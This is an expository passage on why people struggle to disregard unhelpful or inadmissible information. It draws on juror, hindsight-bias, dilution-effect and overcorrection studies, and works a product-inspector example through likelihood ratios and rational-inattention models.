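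*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) reports a newer, preregistered test with 1,432 American participants, who listened to the evidence in a deliberately ambiguous theft case. An unauthorised recording of the defendant's phone call made guilty verdicts much more common. His criminal record, which the researchers had expected to be damaging, never had a significant effect, even after they tried several times to make it more prominent or more relevant. This does not show that jurors can disregard a criminal record, because in this study the record had no measurable influence for them to overcome.

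Engel and colleagues also tested four remedies for the influence of inadmissible evidence. Some participants were simply told to ignore it. A second group was told that this would be difficult and take effort, and a third was told why it mattered for a fair trial. The last group could earn a bonus by reaching the same verdict as the majority of people who had never encountered the evidence. The remedies reduced the evidence's influence but did not eliminate it.

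### The case that people do not want to ignore it

An experiment by Kassin and Sommers, published in 1997, suggests that jurors' difficulty in setting evidence aside is not only one of ability. College students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The evidence was weak apart from a recorded phone call in which he incriminated himself. Without the call, 24 percent voted to convict. When the judge allowed the call as evidence, 79 percent did. When the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, 55 percent still did. But when the judge excluded it because the recording was too unclear to make out, 24 percent did, the same as without the call.

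The students in both excluded conditions had learned of the same call and had been told to disregard it. If people could not set aside what they know, both groups should have failed. It seems more likely that many students in the first group saw no good reason to free a murderer because of a missing warrant.

Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) extend this explanation to the whole field in *Intentionally Biased*. They point out that earlier researchers gave participants a fact the researchers considered irrelevant and assumed the participants agreed. When the fact influenced the answers, the researchers concluded that it had done so against the participants' will. Dietvorst and Simonsohn ran four studies to check whether participants agreed that such facts were irrelevant.

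Dietvorst and Simonsohn's first study returned to the best-known experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people the answer to a question about a historical conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and found they overestimated how many others would have chosen that answer. Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked participants whether knowing the answer would make such estimates more accurate, and 73 percent thought it would, according to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* (2019). The second study described the task involving companies' earnings, and most participants expected a person with the extra information to predict other people's forecasts better than a person without it.

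This belief has some basis. Under the law of iterated expectations, an informed person should disregard the true earnings only if she can work out for herself what the report alone implies. A student who is unsure how to read the report can reasonably treat the earnings as a clue to what competent readers would have forecast, if such readers are usually roughly right. Her mistake would then be giving the clue too much weight, as the inspector did with the remark. The students who guessed about the flickering pictures also had some reason to think the answer relevant, because it showed them what their classmates had to find, but it still cost them money.

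The third study is more important because beliefs about whether a fact helps do not prove that people use it deliberately. Participants first said whether they would use the correct answer to a question, if they knew it, to estimate another person's response. The researchers then chose at random who would learn the answer. Learning it raised the estimates of those who had said they would use it, and only they showed hindsight bias.

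The people who did not intend to use the answer showed no visible bias, though they should have if everyone were unable to set the answer aside. But the study did not randomly assign people to want the answer or not. Those who declined to use it may have been better at imagining an uninformed person's view, and that skill could explain both their choice and their success. They may also have had a small bias that the study did not detect.

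In the fourth study, Dietvorst and Simonsohn addressed part of this problem by changing people's willingness to disregard the call. They gave 571 participants a version of the murder case and found the same difference between the two reasons for excluding the call. A statistical analysis linked this difference to whether participants wanted to use the call. When the judge also explained what would happen if courts allowed searches without warrants, fewer participants voted guilty. The explanation could not have erased the call from anyone's memory, so at least some participants must have been able to disregard it once they saw a reason to.

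This is good evidence that willingness matters. It also explains why instructions that cite illegality were weak in the earlier analysis by Steblay and colleagues, and why paying for accuracy failed in the earlier experiment on companies' earnings. Someone who thinks that knowing the true earnings will help her has reason to use them when money is at stake. But in the fourth study, the effect of the call shrank without disappearing. The jurors who still convicted may have been unpersuaded, or they may have tried to disregard the call and failed. The bonus that Engel and colleagues offered does not settle this either, because a participant who believes the recording may expect people who never heard it to suspect the defendant too.

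### Influence that nobody would choose

To show that people are sometimes unable to ignore a fact, a researcher needs a case in which they would hardly want to use it. Wistrich and colleagues think the settlement demands are close to such a case. A judge might convict a man she knows to be guilty out of a sense of justice, but it is difficult to see why justice would lead her to award less after a low demand and more after a high one. A supporter of Dietvorst and Simonsohn could answer that judges may have used the demand because it is a clue to how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

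That answer does not work for an older study by George Quattrone and colleagues, which Wistrich and colleagues cite. People gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average daytime temperature if the researchers first asked them whether it was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit. Nobody could have taken that number for a hint, so the study shows that a figure can shift a judgment without seeming useful to the person making it. The study differs somewhat from the inspector's situation, because the researchers did not ask people to disregard the number.

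A belief can survive after its basis has gone, an effect called belief perseverance. In a study by Golding and Hauselt, a person secretly working with the researchers made negative remarks about a teaching assistant. Participants who heard the remarks later rated the assistant's niceness at 6.58 out of 10, against 9.33 among those who heard nothing. When the speaker added that she probably should not have mentioned it, the rating was 6.71. When she said she had confused the assistant with someone else, the rating was 8.09. Participants who accepted that explanation had no reason to hold the remarks against the assistant, yet almost half of the original effect remained. Some participants may have suspected that the speaker was covering up an indiscretion, in which case the remaining effect was partly deliberate.

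In the best-known study of the subject, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told them that they had done very well or badly. The researchers later admitted that the scores were meaningless and that all the notes were invented. Students who had received high scores still expected to do well at a real version of the task, and those with low scores expected to do badly. They had already thought of reasons for their results. One had decided that she was good at the task because she liked the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who took her own life. That explanation continued to support her belief after the researchers withdrew her score.

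Similarly, after reading the remark about the earlier batch, the inspector may dismiss a slightly odd measurement on the next page as a harmless quirk of the instrument. If she later decides to disregard the remark, she also has to revise her reading of the measurement, and she may not remember that the remark influenced it. Wistrich and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a vague paragraph about sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once. A reader who learns that its title is "washing clothes" cannot go back to finding it obscure.

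In eight experiments reported in *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, Marks and Arkes (2010) found that people's success in disregarding information depended on source confusion, which means losing track of where a piece of knowledge came from. Someone who no longer knows which of her impressions came from a particular fact cannot remove that fact's influence, however much she wants to.

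Memory also complicates some research on hindsight. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) distinguishes two experimental designs. In the hypothetical design, people who know an answer say what they would have thought without it. In the memory design, people give their own answer, learn the correct one, and later try to recall what they first said. People show hindsight bias in both designs, with material as different as almanac questions, pictures, sounds and tastes. A person in the memory design has a definite answer to remember and no obvious wish to misremember it. But if she has forgotten it, she may deliberately use the correct answer as a clue to what she said, so this design does not cleanly separate being unable to ignore the correct answer from choosing to use it.

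Experiments on thought suppression are perhaps the most famous evidence that people are unable to set aside what they know, but they are less relevant to the inspector. Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear, and the students thought of one more than once a minute. Later, when they were free to think of anything, those who had tried to suppress the thought reported it more often. Wegner's explanation is that people keep checking whether they are thinking of the bear, and each check brings it back to mind. But the inspector only needs to keep the remark from affecting her decision, and she could reject the product while still thinking about the remark. The experiments show that trying to forget something is a poor way to disregard it, which may explain why instructions to disregard information sometimes backfire.

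The experiments suggest that people use much of the information they are told to ignore because they want to, and that some influence remains even when they don't want to use it. The size of this remaining influence probably depends on how much the fact has already shaped their other beliefs. Jurors who learned that the recording was too unclear to make out seem to have been almost unaffected by it afterward, while the invented scores still had a considerable influence on the students.

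### Discredited, excluded and harmful facts

Dietvorst and Simonsohn rely heavily on trials, where the reasons for ignoring a fact differ from the inspector's. A juror who learns that a recording is unreliable no longer has a reason to believe what it seemed to show. If she wants an accurate verdict, she will want to disregard it, and she can do so without acting against her beliefs. Her success shows that people can revise a belief when its support disappears, but not that they can keep a belief and decide as if they lacked it.

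A recording made without a warrant may be accurate, but the law excludes it to protect privacy. A juror who has heard it and obeys an instruction to disregard it may have to acquit a man she thinks is guilty. Because ignoring the recording makes her verdict less accurate, she has a motive to use it even if she is able to set it aside. Judging from verdicts in such cases therefore overestimates how hard it is to set a fact aside.

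The inspector's remark is true and no rule forbids her to use it, but she would decide better without it. Like the juror with the unreliable recording, she wants an accurate decision, so she would disregard the remark if she understood its effect. But she believes it and thinks it will help her, as the juror with the illegal recording does. Similarly, the students who guessed 58 percent knew something true, had no reason to doubt it, and did not see that it was making their guesses worse.

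Roese and Vohs (2012) note in *Hindsight Bias* that experienced decision makers often mistake the bias for ordinary learning. Someone who has seen how a decision turned out should use that knowledge in her next decision, but it biases her if she uses it to judge what anyone could have foreseen at the time. The same fact can deserve full weight in one judgment and none in another, and she cannot tell from the fact itself which judgment she is making.

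If people cannot set such facts aside, a warning will not fully protect the inspector even if she believes it. The value of partial protection depends on how far the remark pushed her past the threshold for approval. It moved her from 0.7 to 0.875, and she approves above 0.8. If a warning removed 40 percent of that shift, she would be at 0.805, so she would still approve and her expected loss would still be 0.18. If it removed half, she would be at about 0.79 and would lose nothing. A remedy that halves the average bias in an experiment can therefore prevent the entire loss for some people and do nothing for others.

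If people can set aside a fact but are unwilling to, a believable warning would be enough. If someone the inspector trusts told her that remarks about earlier batches mislead her, she could go back to rejecting the product. Simply ordering her to ignore the remark would be less reliable, because she would think she was being told to throw away evidence. A bonus for correct decisions could make matters worse, because the remark makes her think approval is the better choice.

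The claim that unhelpful information can always be ignored still fails on this reading. It holds only if people ignore a fact whenever doing so would benefit them, and they won't if they see no reason to. So when the harm of a true fact is hidden from the person who receives it, both readings predict the same decision until something reveals the harm.

Feedback might reveal the mistake, as it did for some of the students who could choose between informed and uninformed guessers. The students learned the true percentage after each choice. The inspector would have to wait to find out whether each approved product was sound, and she would learn little from any single result. When she approves products because of such a remark, she expects 87.5 percent of them to be sound, but only about 74 percent are. On a rough calculation, she would need some 40 approvals to distinguish this shortfall clearly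 from bad luck, and even then she would know only that she had been too confident. The approvals lose money if fewer than 80 percent of the products are sound, and she would need nearly 200 approvals to establish that this was happening. By then, she would have lost about 60 times what she gains from approving one sound product.

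## Knowing which facts to discount

Suppose someone the inspector trusts tells her that weak evidence sometimes sways her too much. To do better, she still has to work out which facts in the file have swayed her and how far to move her judgment back. Psychologists call a deliberate adjustment to remove an unwanted influence a correction.

### What a correction requires

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argue that to remove an unwanted influence, a person must be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to adjust it. Most experiments on correction concern influences that should be ignored entirely. All four conditions are harder to meet when the influence is a true fact that deserves some weight.

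*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) illustrates how hard it is to notice an influence on one's own judgment. Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him. She then wonders whether his race affected her impression. She cannot check, because she knows what her impression is but not how she formed it. The inspector has even less reason to be suspicious, because favourable evidence should make her more confident, and a probability of 0.875 feels the same to her whether or not she has weighed the remark correctly.

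A person who believes a fact is true and relevant may also have no wish to correct for it, like the jurors who heard the illegal recording. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes another example. The researchers asked some Ohio State University students not to let their feelings about a speaker affect their view of his proposal. The speaker had once worked at the University of Michigan, a rival. Midway through the study, Michigan's football team beat Ohio State's, which had been undefeated. Before the game, students who received the instruction reported trying harder to ignore their feelings than students who did not. After the game, they reported trying no harder than the others, and the instruction had no effect on their opinions. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for strong feelings that seem justified to them.

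The size of an influence is easiest to know when the fact deserves no weight, as when a juror learns that a recording is too unclear to make out. The inspector has to reduce a ratio from 3 to 1.2, so she needs to know how much the remark has moved her and how much it should have. Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020) note in their review of hiring research, *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, that people do not know accurately how much weight they give to information. Even the direction of the influence can be uncertain. Peters and Rothbart found in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that details with no predictive value changed predictions about a person by making him seem more or less typical of a category, so such details could strengthen a prediction or weaken it.

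Someone who knows all this still has to adjust her judgment, and Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, distinguish two ways to do so. She can redo the judgment from the remaining evidence, if enough of it is unaffected by the unwanted influence. Otherwise, she can shift her answer in the direction opposite to the influence, leaving her underlying picture unchanged. If the inspector only shifts her answer, she might lower her stated probability to 0.74 but still plan the next round of tests as if it were 0.875. Strack and colleagues expected such leftover influence on related judgments but had only early evidence for it.

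### Correcting too far

Strack and colleagues tested what happens when people notice a possible influence. Students listened to a series of tones, each preceded by a word, and wrote the words down. For some students, several of the words meant "friendly" or "helpful", and for others they meant "dishonourable". After an unrelated number task, the students heard about Thomas, a research assistant who passes exam questions to a friend in danger of failing. They rated how likeable he was. Before the story, half of them had answered four questions that reminded them of the tones and words but did not mention any influence.

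Students without a reminder rated Thomas at 6.10 out of 9 after the friendly words and 4.95 after the dishonourable ones. With the reminder, the order reversed, to 5.60 after the friendly words and 6.95 after the dishonourable ones. The students seem to have suspected that the words were affecting them and overcorrected, especially for the negative words. Strack and colleagues think they corrected more for these because people expect others to be fairly likeable, and so suspect that negative words have moved them further.

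The result is tentative because each group had only about 20 students, and experiments that use incidental words to influence later judgments have often failed to replicate. When the students described Thomas in their own words, the reminder removed the influence but did not reverse it.

Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model explains how people can overshoot. According to the model, a person who finds a possible bias forms a theory of its direction and size, then adjusts her judgment to fit the theory. In the simplest case:

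corrected judgment = unbiased judgment + actual bias − supposed bias

The correction is exact only if she is right about the bias. If she overestimates it, she ends up biased in the opposite direction. If she has no bias, the correction creates one, and if she has the direction wrong, it makes the original bias worse.

Petty and colleagues tested whether people correct for a bias they do not have. Their 56 students read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams by a speaker who had either praised or insulted Ohio State students. Some had little reason to read carefully because the exams were ten years away, and they also had to keep a seven-digit number in mind. On a scale from −16 to 16, they rated the exams at 12.14 after the likeable speaker and 6.00 after the dislikeable one. Others expected the exams the following year and had one digit to remember. Their ratings hardly depended on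 the speaker, at 9.00 and 8.43.

When the researchers told students to disregard their feelings about the speaker, careful and distracted readers corrected in much the same way. Across the two groups, students rated the exams higher after the dislikeable speaker (11.64) than after the likeable one (9.29). Because the careful readers had almost no bias to begin with, correcting for it introduced one. The figures are rough, since each condition had only about seven students, but in an experiment with 120 students, the same kind of instruction also slightly reversed the likeable speaker's advantage.

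People can also overcorrect for information they have good reason to reject. *Overcorrection* (2004), which reviews such evidence and its importance for the law, describes a study in which participants compared two job candidates. One had two positive letters of recommendation. The other had two positive letters and a negative one that turned out to be irrelevant. Participants preferred the second, although the valid evidence about the two was the same.

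Wilson and Brekke surveyed studies that warned people about a bias and found no consistent pattern. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib (2010), they report that warnings sometimes removed the bias, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes had no effect. The Econlib post suggests that an economist might take these mixed results as a sign of rationality, presumably because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But even if the errors cancel on average across many people, each person still acts on her own judgment.

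Suppose another product is sound with probability 0.85, so the inspector would approve it without further evidence. The remark about the earlier batch should raise this to 0.87. If she overcorrects and treats the remark as evidence against the product, with a ratio of 0.6, her probability falls to 0.77. She then rejects the product, although approving it was worth 0.36.

The inspector may never discover this mistake, because she usually learns whether a product was sound only if she approves it. Antler and Bachi (2026), in *Naive calibration*, study a similar problem, in which a decision maker adjusts her prediction rule using past cases, but her own actions affect which cases enter the record. Once the inspector starts rejecting products whenever she sees such a remark, she stops collecting the evidence that could show her she is discounting it too much.

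### The weight she would need to know

The advice to discount only unhelpful facts is nearly circular, because anyone who knew how much weight a fact deserved could give it that weight. To work out the remark's weight, the inspector would have to read it, understand it, and estimate how much more often such remarks appear for sound products than for defective ones.

A record of past cases does not avoid the problem. It might show her that she overrates such remarks, but it would also give her the correct probability, which she could use directly. Jon Elster makes a similar point in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), in a passage that a reader quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that people can learn to distrust their judgment, but that improving it is harder, and "If one were able to, there might be no need to."

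The circularity is only partial, because deciding to ignore a fact can require less knowledge than using it. The inspector should reject the product if the ratio is below 1.71. If a colleague has found that approving products after such remarks loses money, the inspector can reject without knowing whether the ratio is 1.2 or 1.5. This is a good reason to disregard a fact she cannot weigh, but it depends on evidence about similar facts and on her starting point. If the product's initial probability were 0.79, a ratio of 1.2 would raise it to 0.82, and she should approve.

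Working out how much weight a remark deserves also takes effort, which decision theory usually leaves out. Wheeler quotes Savage on someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected, but could not prove, that a theory that allowed for the effort of thinking would run into paradox. Similarly, a bounded decision maker may need more effort to weigh a remark than the remark is worth.

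In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a related problem for buyers of information. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until she has it, but by then she has no reason to pay for it. The inspector likewise cannot judge the remark until she has read it, and by then it may already have affected her. She is worse off than Arrow's buyer in one respect, because she may misjudge the remark even after reading it, while the buyer can judge the information once she sees it.

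### Useless facts and the dilution effect

People often let irrelevant facts weaken the effect of useful ones, even though an irrelevant fact should be the easiest to discount because its likelihood ratio is always 1. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley demonstrated this "dilution effect" in 1981. People predicted very different grades for a student who studied 31 hours a week and one who studied 3. When they also learned irrelevant details, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved towards the average.

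In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested whether people make better judgments when they expect to have to explain them. They had 160 students predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied. Others also learned, for example, that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for more than two months. At least 80 percent of a separate group had rated each of these extra facts worthless for predicting grades. The researchers told the students they did not have to use the information and could predict the university average of about 3.0 if none of it helped.

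Accountability made the students use worthless information more. Half of them expected an interview about their impressions, while the others knew that their answers were confidential. In the confidential group, the average prediction was 0.58 points away from 3.0 without the useless facts and 0.32 points away with them. Among students who expected an interview, the distance fell from 0.62 points to 0.11.

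When the extra facts gave further reasons to expect good or bad grades, students who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the others, so accountability did not simply make them cautious. They seem to have worked harder to use whatever information they had. One student interpreted Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would harm his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness suggested superficiality. The inspector could make the same mistake if her manager asked her to justify every decision, because trying to explain each fact might give her new reasons to rely on it.

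The students may have had a better reason to use these details. People usually mention things in conversation because they are relevant, so the students could have assumed that the researchers included each fact for a purpose. Tetlock and Boettger take this possibility seriously, and *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that it explains part of the effect.

Kemmelmeier (2004) found evidence against that explanation in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. In three experiments with 259 participants, telling people to distinguish useful facts from useless ones did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when they removed the useless facts before making a judgment. Identifying a fact as useless may therefore not be enough to stop it from influencing their judgment. Physically crossing it out seems to help, but people can do this only with facts they already recognise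 as useless.

A more serious challenge is that the judgment people make without the useless fact may be the wrong one. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with known correct answers. People were fairly accurate when they judged useful and useless evidence together, but they overestimated the strength of the useful evidence when they saw it alone. Sanborn and colleagues think that people fill in the missing evidence in a biased way. In these experiments, adding a useless fact made people's judgments more accurate, so the fact was not harmful.

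This makes it harder to interpret Robert's case. Dalal and colleagues describe the predictions based only on study hours as more accurate, but the experiment compared predictions with each other, not with real grades. It does show that people used the same facts differently depending on whether they expected an interview. Predictions that averaged 0.32 and 0.11 points from the university average cannot both be the best reading of the same evidence.

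More recent research suggests that dilution also affects moral judgments. Across four studies with 2,535 participants, *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) found that irrelevant details made people's judgments of good and bad characters less extreme. The result was more robust for bad characters.

People cannot reliably tell from their confidence whether useless facts have affected them, so the inspector could not use confidence to decide which facts to discount. Dalal and colleagues report that confidence tends to rise with the amount of irrelevant information even though accuracy does not. But the students in Tetlock and Boettger's study were less confident when they received the useless facts.

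### Discounting everything

If the inspector cannot tell which facts she overrates, she could give less weight to all of them. A uniform discount is easiest to apply to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because these logarithms add up across independent pieces of evidence. She treats the remark's ratio of 1.2 as 3, and the logarithm of 1.2 is about 0.17 times the logarithm of 3. If she shrinks the logarithm she assigns to every fact by this factor, the remark gets the right weight. Her probability rises only to 0.74, and she correctly rejects the product.

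The next file may contain a fact with a ratio of 6 that she reads correctly. It should raise her odds from 7 to 3 to 14 to 1. Approval would then be worth

14/15 − 4 × 1/15 = +0.67

After the discount, however, the ratio of 6 counts as only about 1.35. Her probability rises only to 0.76, below the 0.8 she needs, so she rejects the product and loses the 0.67. With this discount, a fact she reads correctly would need a ratio of about 26 to make her approve.

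The discount would also make the laboratory test useless to her. It would reduce the ratio for a pass from 4.5 to about 1.28, so she would reject the product whatever the test showed. Whether discounting everything helps her depends on which facts she usually receives. Suppose some files might contain the remark, and she loses 0.18 on average if she overrates it, while the rest contain the laboratory test, and she gains 0.39 if she reads it correctly. Discounting everything would then help her only if more than about 68 percent of the files were of the first kind.

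In practice, the decision maker may misread strong facts. Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to infer too little from strong signals, so discounting all facts equally would add to an error they already make.

A milder discount would work better in this example. If she shrank every logarithm to 0.4 of its felt size, the remark would count as 1.55 and the laboratory result as 1.83. These values fall on opposite sides of the 1.71 she needs for approval, so she would decide correctly in both cases. But she could choose 0.4 with confidence only if she already knew roughly how strong the facts were and how strong they felt.

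The milder discount also works only because the laboratory result feels stronger to her than the remark. A uniform discount weakens every fact without changing which ones feel stronger. If the remark were a vivid story that felt like a ratio of 6, any discount large enough to stop it from changing her decision would also stop the laboratory result from doing so. She would have to discount the two differently, which requires knowing which one she had overrated.

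### Rules that fix in advance what to ignore

People can nevertheless do very well by ignoring information. In 1971, the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared a university committee's predictions of success in graduate school with simple statistical ones. Even a formula that used a single variable, such as an applicant's grade average, outperformed the committee, which had much more information. The philosophers Bishop and Trout write that, in about half a century of research, very simple prediction rules have often been more reliable than people with great experience and training.

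The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have found similar "less-is-more" effects. A person using one of their rules, take-the-best, first compares two options on the most reliable cue. If that cue favours one option, she chooses it and ignores the other cues. Otherwise, she moves on to the next cue. In several tests on new cases, this rule has predicted better than statistical methods that combine all the cues, although those methods often fit the original data better.

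Leaving out a useful cue can improve predictions. Suppose a cue moves a product's quality score up or down by 1 point, while other influences scatter the scores with a standard deviation of 10. Ignoring the cue adds 1² = 1 to the average squared error. Using it requires estimating its effect from past products. With n past products, evenly divided between those with and without the cue, the error in that estimate adds about 10²/n. With 25 past products, using the cue adds 4, so ignoring it is better. Using the cue improves predictions only when there are more than 100 past products.

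These results are consistent with Good's theorem, because his ideal decision maker would allow for the uncertainty in her estimate and give the cue a suitably small weight. The simple rule does better than taking an unreliable estimate at face value, which is close to what the inspector does with the remark.

Wheeler's World Cup example suggests that ignorance can help even a more idealised reasoner, but the bettor benefits only by declining to look at the coin. Once she has seen it, her method of choosing leads her to pay to get out of the bet. The example therefore supports refusing some information in advance, but it doesn't show that she can disregard it afterwards.

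Simple prediction rules also settle what to ignore before a particular case arises. Someone has to choose the cues, usually by studying past cases whose outcomes are known. When a new applicant arrives, the committee does not need to judge whether a charming letter deserves any weight, because its formula does not include letters. The rule therefore avoids the circularity in the individual case, but only because someone has already found out which kinds of facts are useful.

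The inspector could follow a rule that excludes all remarks about earlier batches. As long as such remarks have a ratio of 1.2, she loses nothing by ignoring them for products that start at 0.7, since she should reject those products anyway. But if the factory began making successive batches from the same materials and the ratio rose to 6, she would lose 0.67 each time the rule made her disregard a favourable remark. If she no longer reads the remarks, she may not notice that they have become useful.

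The inspector could allow exceptions to her rule for unusual cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema but leaves out the fact that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knew about the leg should overrule the formula. But to find such facts, the inspector would have to read the material her rule excludes and decide whether each fact was important enough to justify an exception. She could easily make an exception for a remark about an earlier batch because she gives such remarks too much weight.

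## Models in which the receiver chooses what to process

An inspector who adopts a rule excluding remarks about earlier batches chooses what to ignore before she opens the file. In models of rational inattention, every decision maker makes this kind of choice, and does so as well as possible given limited attention. Free disposal holds in these models, so they help show what it requires.

The economist Christopher Sims gave the theory its standard form in 2003, when he was trying to explain why people's spending and firms' prices respond so slowly to economic news. He distinguished information that is available from information that a person has taken in. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) note in *Rational Inattention* that someone can have the whole internet at her disposal and still process very little of it. These models account for the mental effort of processing information, rather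 than the price of a report or the trouble of fetching it.

### Choosing a perception

The receiver does not know the state, which is whatever matters for her decision, such as whether a product is sound. She first chooses how her perception will depend on the state. She might choose a perception that lets her tell sound products from defective ones almost always, only slightly better than chance, or not at all. She then receives the perception, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the act with the highest expected payoff.

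She chooses the perception that maximizes

expected payoff − λ × I

where I is the mutual information between the state and her perception, and λ is the price of attention. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another. The theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which for states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...)

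Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is in nats. Before a fair coin is tossed, the entropy of the result is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. It falls to zero once the result is known, so someone who sees the result processes about 0.69 nats.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a reason for using this measure. If the receiver learns by asking any yes-or-no questions she likes, and each takes the same effort, the mutual information is proportional to the average number of questions she needs. Sims's 2003 model had a fixed limit on I instead of a penalty. There, λ is how much a little extra capacity would be worth to her.

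### The logit rule

Matějka and McKay worked out how such a receiver behaves when she has a list of acts to choose from. In any given state, the probability that she chooses act i is

P(i) × e^(v(i)/λ) ÷ [ sum over all acts j of P(j) × e^(v(j)/λ) ]

Here v(i) is the payoff from act i in that state, and P(i) is how often she chooses act i across all states. She is more likely to choose an act if it is good, and also if it looked promising before she examined it. The more effort attention takes, the more she relies on her first impressions and the less on the true payoffs. If all the acts look alike beforehand, the P terms are equal and cancel out, which leaves the logit formula that economists already used widely to describe choices between products or means of transport.

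The receiver makes mistakes, but she chooses which kinds to risk. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who decides whether to hire an applicant. He rarely misses an outstanding candidate or hires a terrible one. He often misjudges borderline candidates, because those errors do him little harm and avoiding them would take a lot of attention. If his initial opinion of an applicant is high or low enough, he does not study the application at all.

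### An example with two states

Suppose two states are equally likely. The receiver gets 1 for choosing the act that fits the state and 0 otherwise, and each nat of information she processes reduces her payoff by 0.5. Neither act looks better beforehand, so under the logit rule she chooses correctly with probability e² ÷ (1 + e²), or about 88 percent. The table compares this accuracy with others she could have chosen.

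| Probability of being right | Nats processed | Cost of attention | Payoff after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 88% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The receiver could become certain, but the last few percentage points of accuracy aren't worth the processing they require. If the reward for a correct choice were 2 instead of 1, she would process more and be right 98 percent of the time.

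How much she processes also depends on her starting beliefs. If neither state starts with a probability above 0.88, she processes just enough to become 88 percent sure of one or the other. If one state starts with a probability of 0.9, she processes nothing and chooses the act that fits that state. More attention could make her more accurate, but not by enough to justify the effort.

### Why the receiver cannot end up worse off

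The proof that information never hurts this receiver takes one step. Let V₀ be the best payoff she can expect without information. One of the perceptions open to her is the constant one, which is the same in every state. It contains no information, so it costs nothing, and it leaves her beliefs alone, so she chooses as she would have anyway and expects V₀. The best perception on the list is at least as good as this one:

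max [ expected payoff − λ × I ] ≥ V₀ − λ × 0 = V₀

In the example, V₀ is 0.5 and the best perception gives her 0.72. The same reasoning applies to a new message from someone else. She can choose a perception that is the same whatever the message, or a coarse one that is the same for several messages. Making a perception coarser never increases its mutual information, so it never takes her more effort.

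This is the standard argument about constant rules, applied before the signal arrives. The receiver arranges not to perceive the signal, so she never has to ignore something she knows. The result also goes further than Good's theorem in one respect, because processing information takes this receiver effort.

The proof does not require mutual information either. It works with any measure of cost that is never negative and is zero for the constant perception. Free disposal therefore holds whichever such measure economists use for attention.

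Matějka and McKay also show that the receiver never uses attention to distinguish between two perceptions that would lead her to the same act. Reading the remark about the earlier batch correctly would not change the inspector's decision, so she would give it no attention if it were the only evidence available.

Suppose instead that she can examine the product in any way she likes, but each nat of information she processes reduces her payoff by 1. Under the formulas, her best strategy is to look for evidence that leaves her either 99 percent sure that the product is sound, so that she approves it, or only 36 percent sure, so that she rejects it. Her expected payoff after the reduction is 0.23, compared with 0 for rejecting everything. If each nat reduced her payoff by more than about 4.4, she would reject every product without examining it.

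### What the proof takes for granted

The receiver has to choose her perception before the message reaches her. If the inspector sees the remark and understands it before she has decided whether to read it, she can no longer choose the constant perception. A conspicuous shape in a laboratory display can attract attention this quickly, and a familiar word is hard not to read.

Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions with plenty of information available, and less well for quick decisions in new situations. A personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines matter and may look only at those, and a driver knows where to look for road signs. But if the car in front has a puncture and spins out of control, the driver is unlikely to pick out exactly the most useful information in time.

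This is also their answer to the objection that people with limited minds could hardly solve such a complicated problem. They say a person can work out a good strategy once and reuse it many times, or learn it through experience. The inspector could learn in this way which pages of a standard file to read, but that would not help her with an unfamiliar file. The standard model includes the effort of processing information but not the effort of working out what to process.

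The receiver must also know how likely each state is and how often each message appears in each state. In the two-state example, if she wrongly believes that one state has a probability of 0.9, she processes nothing and is right half the time, when she could have been right 88 percent of the time. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the model still works with mistaken beliefs, but that the mistakes can do more damage because they also misdirect attention.

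A message can harm a receiver who is mistaken about how accurate its source is. Suppose one state has a probability of 0.6, so a receiver who ignores all messages is right 60 percent of the time. A source is right 55 percent of the time, but she thinks it is right 88 percent of the time. Given that estimate, she sensibly judges the source well worth her attention and follows it. She is then right only 55 percent of the time, and she has also used up attention.

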